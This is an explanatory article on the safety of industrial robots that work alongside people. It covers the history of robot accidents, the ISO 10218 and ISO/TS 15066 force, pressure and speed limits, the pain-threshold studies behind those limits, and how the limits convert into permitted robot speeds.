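# Safety of robots that work alongside people: force and speed limits, certification, and the step from factory to home

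## What does it mean for a robot to work alongside people?

Industrial robots are programmable machines, mostly jointed arms, that move parts and tools through a set sequence of positions. Factories have kept them behind fences for most of their history, and still fence the fast and heavy ones. Other installations have no fence, and people reach into the robot's space, hand it parts or brush against it while it runs. International standards limit how hard such a robot may touch a person, how fast it may move and how close it may come. They also set out how the firm that installs the robot must check that it stays within those limits.

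### Why the fences came first

An ordinary industrial arm carries nothing that would detect a person. It runs its program whether or not somebody is standing in the way.

The first known death caused by a robot happened in January 1979 at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, where an automated storage system used one-ton vehicles to carry castings to and from tall racks. Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford employee, entered the third level to look into a malfunction, and a vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1987). His family argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A jury ordered the manufacturer, Litton, to pay $10 million, and Litton later settled for less.

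In July 1984 a die-casting operator was fatally pinned between the back end of a robot and a steel pole. He had got past a safety rail, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) responded with an alert, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984). It recommended barriers with gates that stop the robot when they open, backed up by motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors. It also recommended that operators never be within reach of a running robot.

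Both men died during jobs outside normal production, which fits a wider pattern. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors at OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cites studies in Sweden and Japan indicating that many robot accidents happen during installation, programming and maintenance. A fence protects people well while the robot does its usual work, but much less when someone has a reason to go inside.

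### Why firms want the fence gone

A fence takes up floor space, and NIOSH had already noted that a robot often needs more room than a worker doing the same task. A fence also rules out jobs that a person and a robot could share. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, lists examples such as fetching parts, feeding machines, driving screws and holding a heavy part in position while an employee works on it. These jobs are tedious or awkward and do not need great speed.

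Robot arms that work close to people usually run well below the speeds and loads they are capable of, so that a collision doesn't injure anyone. Partly for that reason, they remain a minority. IFR's *How robots work alongside humans* puts "cobots", the everyday word for light arms sold for use near people, at 10.5% of the 541,302 industrial robots that firms installed in 2023. IFR expects cobots to complement faster conventional robots, which will continue to do the high-volume work.

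### Degrees of sharing

IFR's *What Are Cobots* sets out a scale of how closely people and robots work together. At one end, the robot works in a fenced cell where people normally do not work. In coexistence, there is no fence, but the person and the robot keep to separate spaces. In sequential collaboration, they take turns in the same space. For example, the robot sets a gearbox housing on the bench and withdraws, and the worker then fits the seals. In cooperation, both work on the same part at the same time, and both are moving. At the far end, the robot adjusts to the worker in real time, for example by tilting its gripper to match the angle at which the worker holds out a part.

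Most unfenced installations are of the coexistence or sequential type. IFR (2020) judged that real-time adjustment was unlikely to appear soon in most manufacturing, because the robot's movements would no longer be fully predictable and the firm would have to make sure that every movement the robot could make is safe.

Organisations define these labels differently. In *Guidelines for safe collaborative robot design and implementation*, from the Australian state regulator SafeWork NSW, "cooperation" means taking turns, whereas in the IFR's scale it means moving at the same time. For safety, an installation's label matters less than whether a person and a moving robot can be in the same space at the same moment and whether the design allows them to touch.

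Engineers have four techniques for letting robots and people share a workspace safely. With monitored standstill, the robot stops when someone enters its workspace and stays powered while the control system checks that it does not move. With hand guiding, a worker steers the arm directly, and it moves only while the worker holds down a control. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors detect people, and the robot slows or stops so that it never reaches anyone while moving. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but only with forces and pressures below set limits.

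Installations often combine the four methods. A robot can run fast while nobody is near, then slow to a speed at which contact is tolerable when someone approaches. Standstill is not enough on its own, because a robot that only stops for people does little work with them, and OSHA describes it as a method to use with one of the other three.

### The application, not the robot

A worker who bumps into a light robot arm, one that can lift three kilograms and is moving foam blocks with a soft gripper, feels a nudge. If a blade replaces the gripper, the same bump at the same speed cuts the worker, because the force acts along an edge instead of spreading across a padded surface. A sharp piece of sheet metal held in the soft gripper would also cut the worker.

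Whether the arm is safe near people therefore depends on what it holds, what it does and what is around it. OSHA warns that harmless-looking robots with payloads as low as three kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications.

The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, adopted this view in its 2025 edition. The earlier edition defined a "collaborative robot" as a type of machine. The new one replaces that term with "collaborative application", meaning a robot installation designed to let people enter the robot's space while it operates. An application includes the robot, its tool, the workpiece, the task program and the supporting machinery. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the two editions clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and count this shift among the central changes.

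A member of the committee behind the standard, writing in ELE Times, argued that any robot can work in a collaborative application given the right external equipment, such as a laser scanner. Even a large welding arm can qualify if it reliably stops before anyone reaches it, while a cobot may not qualify if its tool is a knife.

### Standards, laws and who answers for what

A standard is a written set of requirements that experts have agreed on. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes standards but cannot enforce them. Roberta Nelson Shea, who chaired the working group for the revision and works for the cobot maker Universal Robots, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the group had 160 members, most of them from industry.

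Standards gain authority in several ways. National bodies adopt them. *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025) reports that the United States has adopted the 2025 texts as its own standard, R15.06-2025. Buyers also write standards into contracts, as OSHA recommends. In the European Union, a machine that meets a standard listed in the EU's official journal is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The law itself is usually broader than the standards. US law requires employers to keep a safe workplace and sets binding rules on matters such as machine guarding and cutting off power during maintenance.

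Safety standards for machinery come in three types. Type A standards give principles for all machines; the main one is ISO 12100, on risk assessment. Type B standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines, such as the reliability of control systems. Type C standards, such as ISO 10218, cover one kind of machine. Where a type C standard conflicts with a more general one, the type C standard takes precedence.

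ISO 10218 has two parts because responsibility for safety passes from one firm to another. The manufacturer builds the robot, follows Part 1 and documents the arm's capabilities, including functions that limit its speed or force. The manufacturer cannot know whether the customer will fit a gripper or a blade, so the standard treats the robot as "partly completed machinery". The integrator, the firm that combines the robot with its tool and safeguards, follows Part 2 and is responsible for the safety of the finished installation. The employer trains the workers, maintains the equipment and checks that nobody has changed the safety settings. Many employers buy an arm and set it up themselves, and Nelson Shea points out that Part 2 then applies to them, though they may not realize it.

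The Ford case shows how badly this division can fail. Litton wanted Ford to reimburse it for the settlement, saying Ford had promised to train its own workers and to let nobody into the storage area unless the lock-out, which cuts the machine's power, was on. The Michigan Supreme Court refused in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), because the family had sued Litton for its own negligence and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such a loss.

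### A risk assessment, step by step

The integrator's main tool is the risk assessment, which systematically lists the hazards, how severe and likely they are, and the measures that reduce them. OSHA describes the procedure in seven steps, which the following example condenses to six. In the example, an arm picks small steel brackets from a tray and places them in a machine, and an operator refills the tray every few minutes.

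1. **Describe the use.** The team, which should include the people who will work there, writes down what the robot does, how far it reaches and who comes near it. It also records foreseeable misuse, such as an operator who straightens a bracket without waiting for the arm to move away.
2. **List the tasks.** Refilling the tray is one. Others are teaching the robot its path, clearing a jam and sweeping the floor. The 2025 edition of Part 2 has 22 kinds of task to consider, up from ten in 2011.
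3. **Find the hazards in each task.** During refilling, the gripper could press a hand against the tray, and the moving arm could strike a forearm or, if the operator leans in to look, the head. The brackets have sharp edges.
4. **Estimate each risk.** The team rates how bad the injury could be, how often the operator is exposed and how easily the operator could get out of the way. For the trapped hand, exposure is high, since the operator refills the tray all day, and there is little time to pull back. The rating also determines how reliable the safety functions must be.
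5. **Reduce the risk, beginning with the design.** The best remedy is a tray that the operator can refill from a spot the gripper never reaches. Failing that, the integrator can round the gripper's edges, slow the arm and limit its force. Signs and training may supplement such measures, but for any risk that starts at medium or above they cannot be the main protection.
6. **Check, record and repeat.** The integrator measures force and pressure wherever contact could occur and compares them with the permitted values. The team then rates the remaining risk, goes back to the design if it is still too high, and trains the operators on the result.

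The risk assessment has to be revisited when the bracket changes shape, the program runs faster, or an identical arm is installed elsewhere in the plant. Location matters because an arm beside a walkway may push a person aside, while the same arm beside a wall could pin them.

### How the rules developed

The present rules took shape over nearly twenty years:

- **2006:** ISO published ISO 10218-1, which covered the robot alone.
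- **2011:** A revised Part 1 appeared together with the first Part 2, on integration. Part 2 named the four collaborative techniques but gave little detail on how to apply them.
- **2016:** ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that supplemented the standard, supplied the missing detail, including the first limits on force, pressure and speed for contact with people.
- **2025:** New editions of both parts came out in February. Part 2 absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, and monitored standstill became a supporting safety function alongside the three remaining techniques. Nelson Shea expected the withdrawal of the 2011 edition in spring 2027.

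The new edition, ISO (2025), excludes household products and service robots that the public can access. Part 2 also excludes movement hazards when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. A separate standard for robots that must balance as they walk is still in draft.

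## How hard may a robot press on or strike a person?

Power and force limiting permits contact, so the integrator has to know how much contact is acceptable. The limits from ISO/TS 15066 now appear unchanged in an annex of ISO 10218-2, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli note in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). They set a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each of 29 points on the body.

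### Squeezes and blows

The limits depend on whether the body part can move away. In quasi-static contact, the robot presses it against something that doesn't move, as when a gripper comes down on a hand lying on a tabletop. The force builds up and lasts until the robot stops pushing or backs off. In transient contact, the robot strikes a body part that is free to recoil, and the force rises and falls within a fraction of a second. ISO/TS 15066 puts the boundary between the two at half a second.

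A single accident can include both a blow and a squeeze. For example, a gripper may strike a hand, then push it down onto the table and hold it there.

People tolerate a brief blow better than a lasting squeeze of the same force. ISO/TS 15066 therefore sets the limits for brief (transient) contact at twice those for lasting (quasi-static) contact for most of the body.

### Why force and pressure have separate limits

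Force is the total push, measured in newtons (N). Ten newtons is roughly the weight of one kilogram. Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on, and the robot standards give it in newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²).

On the back of the hand, the quasi-static limits are 140 N and 190 N/cm². If a padded arm presses on the hand over an area of 20 cm², the pressure limit alone would allow 3,800 N, the weight of nearly 400 kilograms, but the force limit restricts it to 140 N. If the narrow metal rim of a gripper presses on the same hand over 0.6 cm², a force of 140 N would produce 233 N/cm², so the pressure limit reduces the permitted force to 114 N. In practice the permitted force is lower still, because a rim seldom presses evenly and the limit applies to the highest pressure anywhere in the contact area.

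Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, write the rule as a curve. For a contact area A, the highest permitted force is

- F = p_max × A, as long as A is smaller than F_max / p_max
- F = F_max, for any larger area

where p_max is the pressure limit and F_max the force limit. For the back of the hand, the curve flattens at about 0.74 cm². Since the real contact area is rarely known in advance, the integrator has to check both limits.

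Behrens and Pliske also offer a physiological reason for the shape of the curve. Signals from pain-sensing nerve endings converge in the spinal cord, which passes them on only when their sum exceeds a threshold. Either a few strong signals from a small, hard contact or many weak signals from a broad one can reach that threshold.

Sharp contact shapes fall outside this scheme, because ISO/TS 15066 does not allow them on the robot's surface at all.

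### The limits

*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) reprints the quasi-static limits for all 29 points. The table shows the limits for eight of these points, with the doubled values for transient contact.

| Body region (point) | Quasi-static force (N) | Quasi-static pressure (N/cm²) | Transient force (N) | Transient pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
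| Skull (middle of the forehead) | 130 | 130 | none | none |
| Face (chewing muscle) | 65 | 110 | none | none |
| Neck (neck muscle) | 150 | 140 | 300 | 280 |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 | 120 | 280 | 240 |
| Abdomen (abdominal muscle) | 110 | 140 | 220 | 280 |
| Upper arm (deltoid muscle) | 150 | 190 | 300 | 380 |
| Hand (back of the non-dominant hand) | 140 | 190 | 280 | 380 |
| Thigh (thigh muscle) | 220 | 250 | 440 | 500 |

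The doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead or face, for which ISO/TS 15066 gives no transient values. Under the specification, designers should prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable. An arm that could swing into the face of somebody leaning over a tray therefore needs another safeguard, such as a lower mounting position or a sensor that stops the arm.

Each region of the body has a single force limit, but the pressure limit varies from point to point within it. On the hand, the force limit is 140 N, and the pressure limit ranges from 190 N/cm² on the back of the non-dominant hand to 300 N/cm² on the pad of the dominant index finger.

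### Where the numbers come from

The pressure limits are based on an experiment at the University of Mainz, funded by the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV). An earlier literature review by the same university had found no systematic, standardised measurements of pressure pain across the body. The experiment's final report is *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014).

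The team recruited 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in metalworking firms. Each volunteer sat or stood in a support that held the body part still while a machine pushed a square metal probe against the skin. The probe had rounded edges and corners and a face of about 1.9 cm². The force rose by 5 N per second at most points, but by only 2 N per second on the temple, the chewing muscle and the neck muscle, because those places are more sensitive or easier to injure. The volunteer pressed a button when the pressure became barely noticeable pain, and the probe withdrew. The machine recorded the force, and a thin film on the probe recorded how the pressure was spread.

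The team repeated this three times at each of the 29 points. It left out the eyes, larynx and female breast because of medical risk or particular sensitivity, and the feet because workers wear safety shoes.

The force at which volunteers began to feel pain varied widely. On the chewing muscle, the median was 15 N, and the 10th to 90th percentiles spanned 9 to 26 N. On the pad of the non-dominant index finger, the median was 58 N and the same percentiles spanned 35 to 102 N. Women had lower thresholds than men at every point, and metalworkers had higher ones than other volunteers. Age made little difference.

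ISO/TS 15066 sets its limit at the 75th percentile of volunteers' pain thresholds. Three out of four volunteers felt pain at or below that level, so a contact exactly at the limit would hurt most people slightly.

The force limits instead draw on recommendations that the German accident insurers published in 2009 and updated in 2011, based on a review of existing literature. The recommendations aimed to prevent injury, not pain. According to Muttray and colleagues, they did not allow bleeding wounds that go deeper into the skin and tissue, fractures or other lasting damage to the skeleton. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call the limits for blunt contact preliminary because nobody had verified them by experiment.

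The table's pressure limits therefore describe where pain begins, while its force limits are closer to where injury begins. For the chewing muscle, the force limit of 65 N is more than four times the 15 N at which half the Mainz volunteers reported pain, although the small Mainz probe would be expected to hurt at a lower force than a broad surface.

### What later volunteers felt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, ran the most complete set of follow-up tests, and Behrens and colleagues analysed the results. The tests involved 112 volunteers in five groups and covered 28 of the 29 points. Physicians ruled out the neck muscle because nerve tracts that control vital functions run close to it.

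The team squeezed volunteers with a hand-cranked version of the Mainz machine and struck them with a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg, roughly the effective mass of a light robot arm in a collision. The operator raised the speed in steps of 0.05 m/s, or 0.01 m/s for the head, until the volunteer said "stop". The team used two probes for both squeezes and blows, the Mainz square for pressure and a foam disc 3 cm across for force. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow.

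The team used about 29,000 observations to calculate the 75th percentile for a workforce that is 70% male. The next table compares these proposed force limits with the official ones.

| Body point | Squeeze, ISO/TS 15066 (N) | Squeeze, Behrens and colleagues (N) | Blow, ISO/TS 15066 (N) | Blow, Behrens and colleagues (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 65 | 40 | none | 70 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 80 | 280 | 110 |
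| Upper arm | 150 | 100 | 300 | 110 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 150 | 280 | 250 |
| Palm | 140 | 150 | 280 | 330 |
| Index fingertip | 140 | 150 | 280 | 390 |
| Thigh | 220 | 140 | 440 | 200 |

The official limits are too high to prevent pain in the chest, upper arm and thigh, in some cases more than double the level at which pain begins. They are about right for the hand, and stricter than necessary for blows to the palm and fingertips. The hand matters most in practice because it is the part people put into a robot's workspace.

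In the same data, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in a blow as in a squeeze when the contact was blunt, which is close to the official factor of two. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the body point, so a single factor is too high for some points and too low for others.

The official pressure limits fared worse. For squeezing the thigh, Fraunhofer proposes a limit of 70 N/cm², while the official one is 250. For the breastbone, it proposes 50, while the official limit is 120. To find out why, the team had tested a control group of eleven people with the same probe as in Mainz. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures were on average 2.8 times as high as the control group's. On the abdominal muscle, the pressure was 335 N/cm² in Mainz and 49 in the control group. The forces roughly agreed, though.

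Behrens and colleagues argue that the Mainz pressures cannot be right for soft tissue. A pressure of 335 N/cm² over even one square centimetre of the probe would mean a force of about 335 N, but Mainz reported only 36 N at that point. The most likely source of error is the pressure at the probe's corners. The pressure film did not reach them, so the Mainz team had to extrapolate, and the team itself found that most of the load on soft tissue passed through the corners and edges. The Fraunhofer team also had to estimate the pressure at the corners, and it ran out of money before it could check its method by computer simulation.

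An independent study supports the Fraunhofer results. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports measurements of 90 Korean men at 15 points, and their thresholds were on average only about 1.2 times those of the Fraunhofer control group. Behrens and Pliske conclude that the Mainz pressures do not represent people's actual pain thresholds and strongly recommend replacing them. The Fraunhofer control group had only eleven people, but chance alone does not easily explain so large a disagreement with Mainz. The 2025 standard nevertheless kept the Mainz values.

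A Korean group showed how much a result depends on the test set-up when it struck volunteers who were not strapped in place. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) used a 13 kg pendulum to strike the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32, starting at 0.8 m/s and going no higher than 2 m/s. They used two metal strikers, a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm and a wedge whose edge had a radius of 5 mm.

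With the cylinder, the 75th percentile for pain was 272 N on the upper arm and 311 N on the thigh. With the wedge, the figures were 168 N and 255 N. All four are below the official transient limits of 300 N and 440 N, so pain began below the limits in this study too. However, the cylinder result for the upper arm is more than twice the Fraunhofer figure. The strikers differed in shape and material, and the Korean volunteers could recoil and were all young men. A force limit that doesn't specify the contact surface is therefore a rough guide at best.

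### Is pain the right criterion?

According to Behrens and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 treats any unintended contact as a hazard that must not go beyond the onset of pain or cause even a slight injury. An obvious objection is that pain in healthy adults is a poor guide to injury in a workforce.

Pain is a sensation, not a property of the body, even when its threshold is given in newtons. Muttray and colleagues make this point about their own data, and they warn that the results do not readily apply to people who are ill. All the later studies excluded volunteers with relevant medical conditions, and Han and colleagues also asked theirs, in the 2022 trial, to come rested and fed. Factories also employ people who are tired or whose medication makes them bruise easily. Children and frail people differ even more from the volunteers tested, which becomes important once robots enter homes.

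Another weakness is that the limits were measured at single points on the body. Pain thresholds vary considerably even within small areas of skin, so Behrens and colleagues regard each limit as valid only at the point where it was measured, and a robot will rarely hit exactly that point.

The standard reply is that pain is the first measurable effect of a growing load after discomfort, so a limit set where pain begins leaves a margin before injury. Experiments give this some support. The Mainz team made 12,047 measurements and found 16 small bruises, in ten people, all on the pelvis, thigh or calf. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the official summary, concludes that pain thresholds are a safe limit for squeezing healthy people. The Fraunhofer pain tests caused no injuries. Behrens and colleagues also cite early findings that bruising or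 swelling begins at about three times the load at which pain begins.

These results show that a person who stops the machine at the first pain will very probably be unhurt. They don't show this for someone struck at the official limit, because that limit can be higher than the person's pain threshold. For a blow to the upper arm, the limit is 300 N, about 2.7 times the Fraunhofer estimate of the pain threshold (110 N), which uses up nearly all of a threefold margin. With the Korean figure of 272 N for a smooth cylinder, most of the margin remains.

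Pain limits are assumed to inherently protect people from injury. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues tested this assumption, which they say nobody had verified before, in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries* (2023). They struck 22 volunteers with a pendulum at four places on the hand and arm, slowly raising the intensity over several weeks until a bruise or swelling developed. They then compared the existing pain limits with the load at which a quarter of people would be injured (the 25th percentile of the injury thresholds). The pain limits gave suitable protection at some of the four places, but not all.

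Other researchers favor higher limits, because low limits make robots slow. In the 2022 trial, Han and colleagues tested 40 men in their twenties at all 29 points and recorded when pressure became painful and when the pain became unbearable. At nearly every point, the official force limit fell between the two. On the breastbone, pain began at 50 N and became unbearable at 246 N, against a limit of 140 N. Very few of the men developed bruises, and a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. Han and colleagues suggest raising the limits to the level of maximum bearable pain. Behrens and colleagues do not go that far, but they would like standards committees to discuss a criterion based on the onset of injury.

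Tests that slowly pressed on forty fit young men using a hand-turned wheel are weak evidence for raising limits that also have to protect women, older workers and people with health problems. The argument for basing limits on injury instead of pain is stronger, because injury is the harm the rules exist to prevent. But the 2023 study covers only the hand and arm, and deliberately bruising volunteers on the chest or head is hard to justify. For those regions, a pain limit may remain the only kind researchers can ethically measure on living people.

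How often contact happens also matters, because the limits describe what a person should be able to tolerate in an occasional accident. Muttray and colleagues stress that trapping a body part must remain an unwanted event and never become a routine part of the work, whatever the force.

### How a finished installation is tested

An integrator has to show that the installation meets the limits, whatever their weaknesses. In 2023 ISO published ISO/PAS 5672, a test method for measuring force and pressure in contacts between people and robots.

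The test uses a measuring device in place of a human body part. The device contains a force sensor and a film that records the pressure. A spring imitates how far the body region gives way, and a rubber pad on the front imitates skin and soft tissue. The tester changes the spring and the pad to suit the region. ISO/TS 15066 assigns the hand a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre, the skull 150 and the abdomen 10. A stiffer spring produces a higher peak force at the same robot speed, so a measurement with the wrong spring is of little use.

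The risk assessment determines where to measure. In the bracket-picking example, the tester fixes the device between the gripper and the tray. The robot runs its real program at its real speed, with the gripper and a bracket in place. The tester repeats the measurement wherever else the arm could trap or strike someone.

The measurement produces a curve of force over time and a map of pressure. Readings from the first half second must stay below the transient limits, and later readings below the quasi-static ones. Suppose the force on the device peaks at 210 N and settles at 90 N once the robot has stopped. The limits for the hand are 280 and 140 N, so the force passes. But if the film shows a peak of 420 N/cm² under one corner of the gripper, the contact fails, because the transient limit on the back of the hand is 380 N/cm². The integrator could round off the corner or slow the arm down,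 and would then have to measure again.

Zanella and colleagues show that a trapped body part absorbs nearly all the energy of a collision, whereas a free one carries some of it away as it moves. A measuring device bolted in place cannot recoil, so it gives a cautious estimate of a blow to someone who has room to move.

Behrens of the Fraunhofer IFF told The Robot Report that the method has a practical drawback: the integrator can measure only when the work cell is almost finished, so the robot's final speed stays unknown until late in the project. Any change to the robot's program requires a new test. Behrens argued that firms need models that predict, at the design stage, whether a given speed will meet the limits.

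## How is a force limit turned into a speed limit?

Integrators have to choose a robot's speed before there is a work cell to measure, so ISO/TS 15066 includes a formula that converts the force limit for a body part into the highest speed at which the robot may strike it. The formula is easy to apply, but it simplifies the collision, and measurements show that the resulting speed limit can be far too high or far too low.

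### Two masses and a spring

The model treats a collision as two masses, the robot and the body part, with a spring between them. The spring represents the skin and soft tissue, which compress as the robot pushes into them. All motion is along a single line, and the body part is at rest before the impact.

Both masses are effective masses, meaning how heavy something seems at the point and in the direction of the blow, rather than its weight on a scale. A door, for example, seems far heavier when pushed near the hinge than at the handle.

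ISO/TS 15066 gives a fixed effective mass for each region of the human body. The forearm counts as 2 kg, although an average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. The thigh counts as 75 kg, the mass of a whole body, because a standing person cannot pull it out of the way.

The derivation takes four steps, which Zanella and colleagues set out in full:

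1. The robot, with effective mass m_R, arrives at speed v. The tissue compresses until the robot and the body part, with effective mass m_H, move together at a common speed w. Total momentum stays the same, so m_R × v = (m_R + m_H) × w.
2. The kinetic energy before the impact is ½ × m_R × v². Once the two masses move together, it is smaller. The difference works out at ½ × μ × v², where μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H). Engineers call μ the reduced mass.
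3. The missing energy has gone into the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F² / (2k).
4. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its permitted limit, gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μ × k) = (F / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

The speed v is the robot's speed relative to the body part. ISO convention treats the person as stationary, as Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) note in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*. If a worker reaches towards the arm, the hand's speed makes up part of the permitted relative speed.

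ISO/TS 15066 justifies the formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the body absorbs all the lost energy. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula does not need this assumption. The force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, so whether the tissue then springs back does not affect the peak.

### A worked example

Under ISO/TS 15066, a robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole payload (tool and workpiece together). An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg payload therefore has an effective mass of 10 + 5 = 15 kg.

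The limit for a brief blow to either the chest or the hand is 280 N. The other constants come from the specification's table of body regions, which Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) reprint in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*. The 2025 standard uses the same 0.6 kg mass for the hand, according to *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026).

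| Quantity | Chest | Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit F | 280 N | 280 N |
| Tissue stiffness k | 25,000 N/m | 75,000 N/m |
| Effective mass of the body part m_H | 40 kg | 0.6 kg |
| Effective mass of the robot m_R | 15 kg | 15 kg |
| Reduced mass μ | 10.9 kg | 0.58 kg |
| Highest permitted speed v | 0.54 m/s | 1.35 m/s |

A robot arm may hit a person's hand two and a half times as fast as it may hit the chest. The hand is so light that the arm knocks it away after compressing its tissue by about 4 mm, compared with 11 mm for the chest. This more than offsets the effect of the hand's tissue being three times as stiff, which by itself would require a lower speed.

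These speeds are separate from the 250 mm/s limit that is one of the criteria for the lightest class of robot in ISO 10218-1 (KANBrief, 2023).

At the 1.35 m/s calculated for the hand, the arm carries about 13.6 joules of energy, and the hand's tissue absorbs only about 0.5 joules. The arm keeps nearly all the rest and pushes the hand along at about 1.3 m/s. This matters little in open space, but if there is a table edge behind the hand, the arm will trap the hand against it while still carrying most of its energy.

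### What changes the answer

The next table repeats the calculation with one change at a time.

| Change to the example | Chest (m/s) | Hand (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.35 |
| No payload (robot's effective mass 10 kg) | 0.63 | 1.36 |
| Payload of 10 kg (effective mass 20 kg) | 0.48 | 1.34 |
| Posture that halves the effective mass to 7.5 kg | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Contact through a narrow rim of 0.6 cm² | 0.28 | 1.10 |
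| Body part trapped, limit 280 N | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Body part trapped, limit 140 N | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The payload affects the speed limit for contact with the chest but hardly changes it for the hand. When one mass is much smaller than the other, the reduced mass depends almost entirely on the smaller one, so adding weight to an arm that is already 25 times as heavy as the hand has little effect.

Posture matters because an arm, like a door, is harder to move at some points and in some directions than in others. Engineers calculate the effective mass m_u in a direction u as

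1 / m_u = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here M is a matrix describing how hard the joints are to accelerate, and J is the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both depend on the arm's posture, while half the moving mass is the same in every posture. For a Franka Emika arm in one test position, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) report in *ISO/TS 15066* that the half-mass rule gives 5.54 kg and the posture-based formula gives 2.9 kg.

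However, the rule is not always on the safe side. Rustler and colleagues calculated the effective mass of a Universal Robots UR10e arm throughout a pick-and-place task. It was mostly below half the moving mass, but it was higher at the start of the task for a part close to the robot's base. They judged that this part could not realistically hit anything hard in that position because of how it was moving.

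Some of an arm's effective mass also comes from parts that weigh very little. *Preliminary investigation of the design space of geared magnetorheological actuators* (Gingras, St-Jean and Plante, 2025) explains that a joint motor's rotor adds its inertia multiplied by the square of the gear ratio. With the 100:1 gears common in Universal Robots arms, the multiplier is 10,000, an effect that a rule based on weight alone cannot account for.

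Measuring effective mass directly avoids the problem. *AthenaZero* (2026), which describes a two-armed robot designed for low inertia, swung a 1 kg pendulum into several robots and calculated their effective mass from the force over time and the resulting velocity.

The pressure limit makes the permitted speed depend on contact area. In *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox*, Borremans, Crispel and colleagues (2026) replace force with pressure times area in the same energy limit. For the 0.6 cm² rim, the pressure limits reduce the permitted force to 228 N on the hand and 144 N on the breastbone, and the permitted speed falls in proportion.

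Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² lets the robot move twice as fast, but they leave out the separate force limit. On the back of the hand, that limit becomes stricter than the pressure limit once the contact area exceeds about 0.74 cm².

The speed limit is proportional to the force limit, so any uncertainty in the force limit produces the same percentage uncertainty in the speed limit. If the integrator used the 110 N that the Fraunhofer tests suggest for a blow to the breastbone, the arm in the example would be limited to only 0.21 m/s for contact with the chest.

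### A hand that cannot recoil

Trapping a hand lowers the speed limit more than any other change in the table, from 1.35 m/s to 0.26 or even 0.13 m/s. In the formula, pinning the hand against a fixed surface is equivalent to giving it infinite mass, so the term 1/m_H disappears and v = F / √(k × m_R).

Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 halves the force limit for lasting contact but leaves the masses unchanged. If the hand in the example is still treated as a free mass of 0.6 kg, halving the limit gives 0.67 m/s, five times the speed the same model gives for a hand that cannot move.

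The specification adds to the confusion because, as Kirschner and colleagues found, it defines the two types of contact both by whether the body part can recoil and by how long the contact lasts. These criteria can conflict when a robot backs away as soon as it detects a collision, as many now do. If such a robot briefly hits a hand resting on a table, the contact is short, but the hand has no room to recoil. A white paper from the TÜV Austria Group, a testing and certification company, describes transient contact as lasting at most half a second, after which the person can withdraw. An integrator who relies on that description could treat the pinned hand as free, and the formula would then permit a speed of about 1.25 m/s.

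At that speed, Kirschner and colleagues expected the force to exceed both the 280 N limit and the 500 N that their measuring device could bear, so they did not run the test.

### How well the formula predicts real forces

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured 934 impacts with two cobots, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa. The arms moved straight down onto a measuring device that was fixed to a table and had a spring as stiff as a hand. They varied the speed from 0.20 to 0.40 m/s, the distance from the robot's base, and the height above it.

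At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100% depending on where in the workspace the arm struck. It was highest when the arm struck low down and close to the base. The formula gives one number for the whole workspace. The UR10e has about 30 kg of moving mass, so its effective mass without payload is again 15 kg, and the formula predicts 318 N against an immovable hand at 0.3 m/s.

The team fitted an equation to its UR10e measurements that matches them to within about 6%. The equation gives about 390 N at a point 0.7 m from the base and 0.14 m above it, well above the formula's figure, and about 240 N at 0.8 m out and 0.4 m up. The same speed limit is therefore too high at one spot and unnecessarily low at another less than 30 cm away.

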